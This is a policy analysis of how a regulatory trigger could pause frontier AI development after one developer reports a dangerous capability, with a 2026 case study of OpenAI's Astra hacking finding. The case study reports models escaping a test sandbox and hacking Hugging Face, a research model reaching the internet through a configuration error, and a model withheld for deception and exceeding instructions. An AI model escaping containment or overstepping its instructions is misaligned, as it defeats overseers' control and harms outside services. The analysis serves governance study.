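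Regulators have been slow to punish companies that use filings to hold back competitors. The Federal Trade Commission accused ViroPharma of making 43 submissions to the FDA and bringing three lawsuits between 2006 and 2012 to protect its antibiotic Vancocin from generic competition. The commission did not sue until 2017, and the courts dismissed the case because the commission had not shown that ViroPharma was breaking the law at the time of the suit or was about to.

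A drug maker that files a petition can keep selling its own drug. The closest equivalent under a trigger would be a developer that reported a danger in a rival's released model when none of its own models had failed. A regulator should treat such reports as tips and run its own test before it restricts anyone.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics already accuse Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back Anthropic's competitors. They call this regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape regulation to serve themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this charge after Amodei's second essay. Sacks objected that the proposed requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small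 custom models that businesses use.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, similarly argues that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and then keep competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

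Critics are right that fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. An audit with an assumed cost of $20 million would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $20 billion, but 20 per cent if it earned $100 million. Anthropic's proposed federal framework, however, would exempt the smaller company unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. When Sacks made the same charge in October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The burden would be heaviest just above the exemption threshold, where the same audit would take 4 per cent of $500 million in revenue.

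The exemption may not last. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic wants to review the criteria every year and eventually replace the computing threshold with a capability threshold. The rules could then cover a start-up with a small but dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially those that people can download and alter. Lawmakers cannot fully satisfy both these advocates and Sacks.

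Another complaint is that the companies want regulation to replace legal liability. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, argues that liability grows with the harm a product does, whereas audits cost small companies as much as large ones. It adds that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, approved no new major carriers in 40 years. Amodei has since responded, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from claims for harm it causes through carelessness.

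The criticism most relevant to a trigger is that a slowdown could preserve the leading companies' lead. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly made this point, according to Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026). Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei's company is currently winning. NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls* reports that Chinese state media make a similar accusation about American dominance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recommends coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

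The objection applies more strongly to a common halt than to Amodei's plan, which has no industry-wide trigger. The purpose of a common halt is to preserve the reporting company's lead, so no change in the details will make it neutral between leaders and followers. Supporters can only argue that it would be worse for a leader to lose its position by being honest.

Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks instead tells Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down on their own, because they already form a duopoly at the frontier. But companies in a duopoly are each other's closest rivals, so each would still face the first-mover penalty if it stopped alone. They could avoid the penalty by agreeing to stop together, but that would be the cartel Sacks tells them not to form.

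### What the proposers would pay

Amodei's other reply is that Anthropic has already put itself at a disadvantage by acting on its principles. Besides delaying its next model by six weeks, it has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes. Amodei has also written that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June.

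Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, replies that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the delayed training run was due to start. The company kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, since Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

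The costs are probably real, but they don't rule out capture. In Salop and Scheffman's example, the company that profits from the new standard also pays more to comply with it. Gavin Baker, a technology investor whom Olson quotes, thinks that Amodei is sincere and that his proposals would still be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Legislators don't need to decide which motive is stronger if they can write a rule that gives little advantage to anyone who abuses it.

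### Safeguards and their effect on honest developers

The table applies several safeguards to the laggard's false report, with the chance of exposure fixed at 40 per cent.

| Safeguards in force | Laggard's expected gain before any penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| **None: the reporter keeps working** | 18 | 45 |
| **The reporter stops too** | 18 − 10 = 8 | 20 |
| **The reporter stops, and replication rejects nine false reports in ten** | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | 2 |
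| **The reporter stops and may not overtake** | 0 − 10 = −10 | None |

Having a second team replicate the finding before the halt order guards against misuse better than any realistic fine, provided that the freeze during the check is narrow enough that a lagging developer gains little from it. That team must be independent of every competitor. Olson reports that sceptics consider METR, which Amodei has suggested as an evaluator, unacceptable to Anthropic's rivals because of its financial and personal ties to the company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with such a contract may be honest, but a rival forced to stop because of its findings will not believe that. The regulator should choose the second team and pay it from a levy on all covered developers.

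A court could provide a further check. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says that under the company's draft bill, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support (statement in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Court review would make it difficult for a company to stop a rival with a weak report, but it would also take up some of the few weeks before the nearest rival reached the threshold.

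A bar on overtaking would keep the reporter's capabilities, for a limited time after the halt, below those of any developer that was ahead of it on the day it reported. It is the only safeguard in the table that also works against a true report timed for advantage, because it removes the gain without requiring proof of motive. But like the cap on rivals that restart early, it depends on measuring capability well, and it would protect the leader even more than the halt does. The leader may also be tempted to time a report for advantage, which calls for a different remedy. In the example, A profited because the halt blocked B's new model for four months. If the regulator tested finished models first and allowed those that passed to be released within days, most of A's gain would disappear.

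Sworn statements put almost no burden on honest developers. The drug petitions suggest that such statements will not stop a determined company. But if a statement gives the date of the first worrying result, a regulator can check that date against the test logs, and an executive who signs a false date risks personal punishment.

Penalties for bad faith are more dangerous, because an honest mistake can look like a lie. With the test error rates assumed earlier, replication would reject about 47 per cent of honest reports. If every rejected report led to a penalty of 20, an honest developer would face an expected penalty of 9.4 for reporting. In the two-developer game, a joint pause was worth only 5 more than joint continuation, so even a developer that wanted the pause would not report. The regulator should therefore have to prove that the developer knew its report was false before imposing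 a penalty.

Even then, regulators will make mistakes. If they wrongly found bad faith in one rejected report in ten, an honest developer's expected penalty would fall to about 0.9. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the fine needed to discourage concealment would rise from 35 to about 40 for the developer that trusts its own safeguards and loses 7 by reporting.

Penalties for late reports create a similar problem, because a developer that has already missed the deadline can avoid the penalty by never reporting. A lateness penalty of 2 would raise the fine needed to deter concealment from 35 to 45.

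## How far a national halt reaches abroad

These safeguards work only on developers that the regulator can order to stop. Some of the reporting developer's rivals are in other countries, above all in China. A national regulator's power over them depends on where they have their headquarters, customers and computers.

### Legal levers

| Company | Lever | What the regulator can stop | Main limit |
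|---|---|---|---|
| **Based in the country** | Company law | Training, internal use and release | Staff can leave for foreign rivals |
| **Foreign subsidiary or rented data centre of a domestic company** | Company law, through the parent | The same activities abroad | The host country may protect the subsidiary or refuse inspectors |
| **Foreign company that sells in the country** | Market access | Sales and use in the country | The company can leave the market and keep training |
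| **Foreign company that rents computers with the country's chips** | Cloud rules and chip licences | Large training runs on those computers | The company can use other chips |
| **Foreign company that neither sells nor computes there** | Export controls on chips | Future chip purchases | The company keeps the chips it has and can buy others |

A government can order a domestic company to stop training everywhere, including on computers it rents abroad, because the order applies to the company wherever it operates. But the government's inspectors can't enter a foreign data centre without the host country's permission.

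Foreign subsidiaries are harder to control, because they also have to obey local courts. In 1965 the US Treasury told the American company Fruehauf to make its French subsidiary cancel a contract for truck trailers bound for China. A French court put a temporary administrator in charge of the subsidiary so that it could fulfil the contract. A country could do something similar to keep an AI laboratory on its soil running.

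A government can pressure foreign companies by restricting their access to its market. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek after the company said European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek kept training and releasing models. Such a ban makes a company stop development only if it would lose more by leaving the market than by stopping. Bans are even less effective against open-weight models, which people can download elsewhere.

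In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending chip controls to rented computers. According to BIS (2026), the rule should prevent companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

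An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At an assumed 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws. A Chinese company would therefore need far more rented chips than the limit to train a model of that size. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so the company could not easily split the work between data centres. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company.

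During a halt, the department could refuse new licences. But under the rule, data centres already serving these companies had 90 days to get a licence. A similar grace period during a halt would be twice as long as the 45-day lead in the earlier examples.

If a foreign developer has no customers in the country and trains on its own computers, the country can only restrict its future chip purchases. American licences already covered shipments to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, before November, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and that China has ordered few of them while it develops its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years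 behind". Even if he is right, foreign developers could keep using the chips they already have during a halt.

The November rule also formally cancelled a general licence requirement for exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced. A halt order should therefore include its own ban on exporting the halted model's weights. The government can still restrict individual models. Its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). American export controls had previously concentrated on chips and other tools behind AI (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). Such an order keeps foreign users from using an American model, but it does not stop them from building their own.

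### American, European and British positions

An American halt would reach furthest, because most frontier developers are American and foreign ones want American chips. But no American law provides for an industry-wide halt, and President Trump dismisses the need for international guardrails.

The European Union can withdraw a dangerous model from its market even if a foreign company placed it there. But few frontier developers are based in the EU, so most of those it restricted could keep training models elsewhere.

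Google DeepMind is based in Britain but belongs to the American company Alphabet. If Britain alone halted DeepMind's London research, Alphabet could move the work to California. Britain also has less law it could use to order a halt. Before the 2024 election, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. More than a year later, no bill had reached Parliament, according to a LabourList opinion article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), but they can decline both.

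### How soon a foreign developer would catch up

Suppose every domestic developer makes no progress for H months while a foreign developer, L months behind, continues at its usual pace. The domestic lead at the end of the halt is L − H months. If the halt lasts longer than L months, the foreign developer catches up after L months and then stays ahead.

The table applies the earlier estimates of China's lag (6 to 12 months) to halts of different lengths. It then shows how the result for a seven-month lag changes under three assumptions. A negative number means the foreign developer is ahead.

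| Domestic lead left, in months | Two-month halt | Four-month halt | Nine-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lag of 6 months** | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| **Lag of 7 months** | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| **Lag of 9 months** | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **Lag of 12 months** | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| **Lag of 7 months; chip limits halve the follower's pace** | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Lag of 7 months; published methods save the follower 3 months** | 2 | 0 | −5 |
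| **Lag of 7 months; the follower steals the leader's weights on the first day** | −2 | −4 | −9 |

Under each of these estimates, American developers would still be ahead after a two- or four-month halt, as long as nobody steals or publishes anything important. A nine-month halt would erase any lead of nine months or less. It would also lose much of its safety value, because a foreign developer seven months behind would reach the dangerous level two months before the halt ended. The lag may be much shorter in the abilities that matter most. If Chinese developers were only three months behind in hacking, even a four-month halt would let them pass the Americans.

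The row on chip limits is based on the earlier assumption that half of progress comes from larger training runs, and on a second assumption that the limits stop that half completely. The second assumption is a best case, because the follower may already own the chips for its next model. If the limits took effect only after three months, a nine-month halt would leave a lead of one month instead of 2.5 months.

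A follower abroad can use published methods immediately, so Alaga and Schuett's proposal to pause publication matters more internationally than at home, where rivals have stopped too. The follower would also have fewer new models to copy, so its pace would probably fall. If American developers could prevent distillation completely, their lead would be about 13 months on the IFP estimate given earlier, and a nine-month halt would leave them about four months ahead.

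Theft would remove the whole lag at once. The figures in the last row are probably too pessimistic, because a thief with fewer chips might struggle to improve the stolen model at the usual pace. Still, they are a reason for developers to spend the first days of a halt on security. Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to protect its weights, and will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

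### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

Many opponents of a halt expect this. An opinion article in Mint argues that the United States and China could not sustain a pause because each is too afraid of falling behind the other. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers. Amodei, who wants to slow development, gives a similar reason for opposing a full stop: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

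One reply is that a halt can be short. Based on the lag estimates above, a two-month halt would reduce the United States' lead by between a sixth and a third. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also leave some of the lead intact, even if it delayed American developers for the full period.

But a trigger could fire repeatedly. In the earlier example with invented error rates, replication confirmed 1.56 findings a year. If each led to a 90-day halt, American developers would be paused for about 140 days a year, or 4.6 months, and would lose a seven-month lead in roughly 18 months. They might rebuild some of it between halts with their greater computing power. Otherwise, the combined length of the halts would have to stay below seven months to preserve the lead.

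Supporters can also point to export controls, which slow the follower while the leader waits. The United States has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. But its policy may not last. In November Trump suggested that the United States could allow sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the new rule and threatened countermeasures.

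China may also want to avoid the danger for its own sake. President Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China already requires security assessments for certain AI services, though Observer notes that its regulators put significant emphasis on content and social stability. The strength of China's interest will depend on the finding. Evidence that a model can escape its developer's control could persuade Chinese officials to stop similar work, because such a model threatens the country that builds it. But they may see a model that is good at breaking into foreign computers as an asset.

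The remaining reply is that the regulator could order a two-month halt and renew it only if the closest foreign developers had also stopped or accepted the same threshold. With a seven-month lead, the country would risk two of those months to find out whether others would follow. This is a national version of Irving's plan for a company that pauses alone.

China would have to believe that the offer was sincere. Observer reports China's concern that the American calls to slow down are a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants to preserve the American lead and keep the chip controls. Those controls make a halt safer if China refuses to join, but they also make China less likely to join.

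A common halt would be especially hard to ask of China, because it would keep Chinese developers seven months behind. China would have to give up less under a stop-at-threshold rule. A Chinese developer seven months behind would not reach the threshold during a four-month American halt, so it could keep working and would end the halt three months behind. In return, it would promise to stop when it reached the threshold. The United States would give up four months of its lead in exchange for a promise that covered the dangerous models.

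The promise would be worth little if nobody could check it. IFP recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. One way would be to limit the size of training runs and track the chips that could carry them out, but both countries would have to admit inspectors to some of their most valuable data centres.

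### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they added a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' descriptions of the channel side by side. The wording is nearly the same, except that the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

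The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo thinks an AI agent that enters computers in either country without permission would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

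On either description, a threshold finding from a closed test would not qualify. The American state laws on incident reports have the same gap. The gap would be harder to close between governments, because a rival country would learn something about what is possible from even a general warning.

Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, set up a direct way of reporting serious incidents, and let the countries share good practice in testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The third aim would be the most useful for a trigger, because a regulator that wants a foreign halt needs the other government to trust its test. The main result Bessent announced afterwards was a narrower agreement that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. This has no bearing on whether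 a company may train a model. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### National AI safety institutes

Several governments have institutes that could test a model and explain the result to one another. An international network of these institutes first met in November 2024, with ten members that included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The institutes have since tried joint tests, which could help several governments confirm a finding without each repeating all the work. IFP wants the institutes to develop shared guidelines for automated AI research and the technical means to verify agreements.

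But the network cannot order a company to stop, and its members have very different resources. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's help, which a government without its own testers could use to decide whether a foreign finding justified a halt at home.

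### What the nuclear notification treaty requires

Governments already have a legal duty to warn one another about nuclear accidents. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States and China have joined.

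Under the convention, a country must immediately notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any other country that an accident may affect. It must state what happened, when and where, and then supply information that helps those countries limit the harm. The duty begins when an accident has released, or will probably release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. A dangerous fault that engineers find during a test does not trigger the duty. A treaty with the same wording for AI would cover an agent that broke into foreign computers, but not a threshold finding.

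The convention also requires countries only to share information. It gives neighbouring countries no right to close the reactor and does not require anyone to shut down others of the same design. The Soviet Union restarted two of Chernobyl's undamaged reactors within months, and the plant's last working reactor ran until December 2000. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety goes a little further. Under it, a country that cannot bring a plant up to standard should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but the country makes that decision itself and may take its energy needs into account.

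An AI treaty could add the missing step through national law. Each country would have to notify the others of a confirmed threshold finding. Each country's statute would treat that notice as a report, requiring the regulator to test domestic models and allowing it to order a halt. No regulator would give orders on another country's territory. Governments might still hesitate to send a notice if they expected others to respond by banning only their companies' models, much as other countries restricted travel from South Africa after it reported Omicron. The treaty would therefore have to limit restrictions that single out the reporting country.

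### Calls for a global pact

None of the current diplomatic proposals contains such a mechanism. Before the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but the United States and China, whose participation would matter most to a halt, did not join them (The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026)).

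Burnham hopes to bring both into an agreement through the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. In November 2026 he called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

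The guardrails on reporting and independent checks could provide the first two steps of an international trigger. The next step would require the compact to include an agreed threshold and a duty on each government to restrict its own developers after a confirmed finding. Trump's opposition makes such a binding promise unlikely for now. The signing is also planned for a summit in November 2027, and a foreign developer seven months behind today's frontier would have passed that frontier well before then.

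LabourList's article proposes that Britain lead negotiations on an international ban on superintelligence. A ban would not depend on a company reporting a finding, or on rival countries getting the same result in their own tests. Each country would still need to know whether its rivals had stopped, and a ban with no end date would give them much longer to gain from cheating than a four-month halt would.

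## What happened after OpenAI's threshold finding of 2026, and what a trigger would have changed

In August 2026 OpenAI announced the kind of finding that would set off an industry-wide pause under a regulatory trigger. No law required such a pause, so the following months were a test of what happens when one company reports a danger and no other company has to stop.

### The Astra finding

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry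 out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. Anthropic had already delayed the release of Mythos for months over similar worries, but OpenAI also paused some of Astra's development.

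On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer behind it. On a hardened operating system, it gained full control from an ordinary user account.

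OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the finding. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

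### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

A different event led to much of OpenAI's slowdown that summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models lacked their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain them, and that they escaped through a software flaw. Astra was not involved, so the break-in is not evidence of what Astra can do.

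OpenAI's posts make the two events hard to separate. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both as reasons for slowing down. *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, links the two-week training pause to the break-in alone. The table lists the main pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | What it stopped | When | Main reason |
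|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| **OpenAI** | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August, with work resuming piece by piece | The Astra finding |
| **OpenAI** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both events |
| **Anthropic** | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Its own alignment and security work |
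| **OpenAI** | Training of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October | A research model's escape to the internet |
| **OpenAI** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Deception and exceeding instructions |
| **Anthropic** | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

The finding by itself led only to a pause on some Astra work. OpenAI imposed the pause workload by workload, and on 18 August a significant number were still to be moved to more secure systems.

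The September pause began after a research model in a supposedly offline environment used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its own training systems. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access during frontier training and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

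### What rivals and governments did

Rivals kept releasing models. On 10 August, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Meta published Muse Glimmer, whose weights anyone can download. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day OpenAI confirmed the finding, and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but at first gave it only to trusted cybersecurity partners. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* attributes the restriction to the model's hacking ability and says Google wanted to avoid a dispute with the US government like the one over Anthropic's Mythos. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, again only for selected security companies. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying Carbon "shows the pace at which we're pushing the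 frontier".

These restrictions resemble OpenAI's, but Google could have had the idea without the Astra finding, because Anthropic had already restricted Mythos in the same way in April.

Of rivals' actions, Anthropic's delay of its next model is the most likely to have been a response to OpenAI's finding, but Amodei says that the company was raising its own standards and that no incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The delay also came three months after OpenAI confirmed the finding, and a response to a warning about hacking would probably have come sooner.

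It is uncertain how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay does not affect customers' access to its existing models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter points out that OpenAI had slowed by about as much that autumn, which would have left the two companies in roughly the same relative position.

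Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. No rival, including Meta, appears to have publicly attributed a delay to the Astra finding. The finding may still have influenced private decisions, since a company that tightened its security in August would have had little reason to credit a competitor.

No authority appears to have restricted Astra or a rival's model because of the finding either. OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies on testing, but it presented the September conclusion as the result of its own investigation. In July, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* had described the US government's testing of frontier models for hacking as largely ad hoc. Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted an article that linked the finding to his AI Kill Switch Act, which he had already introduced in July.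 The clearest official response was the state lawmakers' non-binding appeal on 3 September for a common slowdown.

The events of 2026 were close to what Alaga and Schuett call voluntary pausing. OpenAI published its finding, its rivals learned of it the same day, and public pressure did not make them stop.

### Did OpenAI pay a first-mover penalty?

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it said that its safety requirements slow the pace of releases. A pause has these effects whatever rivals do. The evidence that OpenAI also lost ground to its rivals is much weaker.

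The best sign of a penalty is Carbon's lead over Astra at the end of October, but Carbon appeared 55 days after Astra's release began and would still have overtaken it if OpenAI had released Astra four weeks earlier. Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra. By Google's own figures, it beat Astra on almost every test. OpenAI had no newer model to compete with Carbon because it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision it made because of the model's behaviour rather than the August finding.

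Share prices and sales are even less informative. Google's stock fell by nearly 10 per cent in after-hours trading on the day it unveiled Carbon, but it also reported weak growth in search advertising that day. A 27-day delay would be hard to see in quarterly revenue, especially since OpenAI also raised its security spending, paused training and changed its products in the same quarter. Anthropic paused some of its training that August too, so OpenAI was never clearly the only company slowing down.

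OpenAI's pause was too short and partial for the case to confirm or refute the first-mover penalty.

### Running the trigger from 7 August

The table compares what happened with what a trigger like the one described earlier would have required, assuming the regulator took 22 days from report to halt.

| Date | What happened | What the trigger would have required |
|---|---|---|
| **7 August** | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical level | A report, and a narrow freeze on steps that are hard to undo |
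| **10–12 August** | Meta publishes Muse Glimmer's weights; xAI releases Grok 4.6 | Muse Glimmer waits for a test; Grok goes ahead |
| **22 August** | OpenAI's largest run is on hold | A second team completes its tests |
| **28–29 August** | OpenAI restarts the run | The halt order takes effect on 29 August |
| **1–3 September** | OpenAI confirms the finding and begins release; Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | Both models wait for the common test |
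| **20–22 September** | OpenAI's research model escapes; Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 | Training is still stopped; Opus waits for the test |
| **28 September** | OpenAI's second training pause is under way | The first 30-day order expires or the regulator renews it |

No existing law would clearly have required OpenAI to describe the danger on 7 August, because the finding came from closed tests that harmed nobody. If OpenAI sent California its summaries of internal risk at the end of each calendar quarter, the one covering this finding would have been due on 30 September, almost four weeks after the release began. California also required a public summary by the time of the release. A European notice could have come earlier, but it would not have had to mention hacking. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

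The wording of a new duty would have mattered just as much. If it had covered only confirmed findings, OpenAI would have reported on 1 September and the halt would have begun on 23 September, 20 days after Astra's release. If it had also covered dangers that the developer could not rule out, the halt would have begun 25 days earlier.

OpenAI announced this finding within a day, but took 29 days to tell the Australian authorities about an intrusion it had discovered. It might have taken longer to announce the Astra finding if doing so had stopped its own training and every other developer's.

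To check the finding, the second team would have needed a less restricted version of Astra than the public got, because the V8 test results come from Astra with the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. Repeating ExploitBench would have added little, since the model may have seen the answers. The two new flaws would have been better evidence, because V8's maintainers could confirm independently of OpenAI that the flaws were real and previously unreported.

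A developer contesting the order could have argued that the successful attacks OpenAI describes, on a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, do not amount to the "many" critical systems in the definition. The regulator could have avoided that dispute if the law had required only that nobody could rule the ability out.

A standing list based on spending would have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and probably xAI. The case for stopping Google is fairly strong, since it announced a model with advanced hacking ability 54 days after OpenAI's announcement, and a rival that close could reach the threshold during a two-month halt. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers testing by outsiders and a hacking assessment against Google's own thresholds, but Google didn't publish it until October. To assess the model in August, a regulator would have needed access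 to it before it was finished.

Anthropic might already have reached the threshold with Mythos, so a trigger with a common hacking threshold could have fired in April, in which case OpenAI would have been among the rivals ordered to stop. There is less public evidence about Meta and xAI. A quick test could have freed either company from the pause within days if its models were well short of the threshold.

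OpenAI had already published on its website most of what a freeze notice would have told rivals, including the kind of danger and the definition it used. The regulator would have added a common test, a deadline and an obligation to stop. Only the regulator's own team would have seen OpenAI's methods for drawing out the ability.

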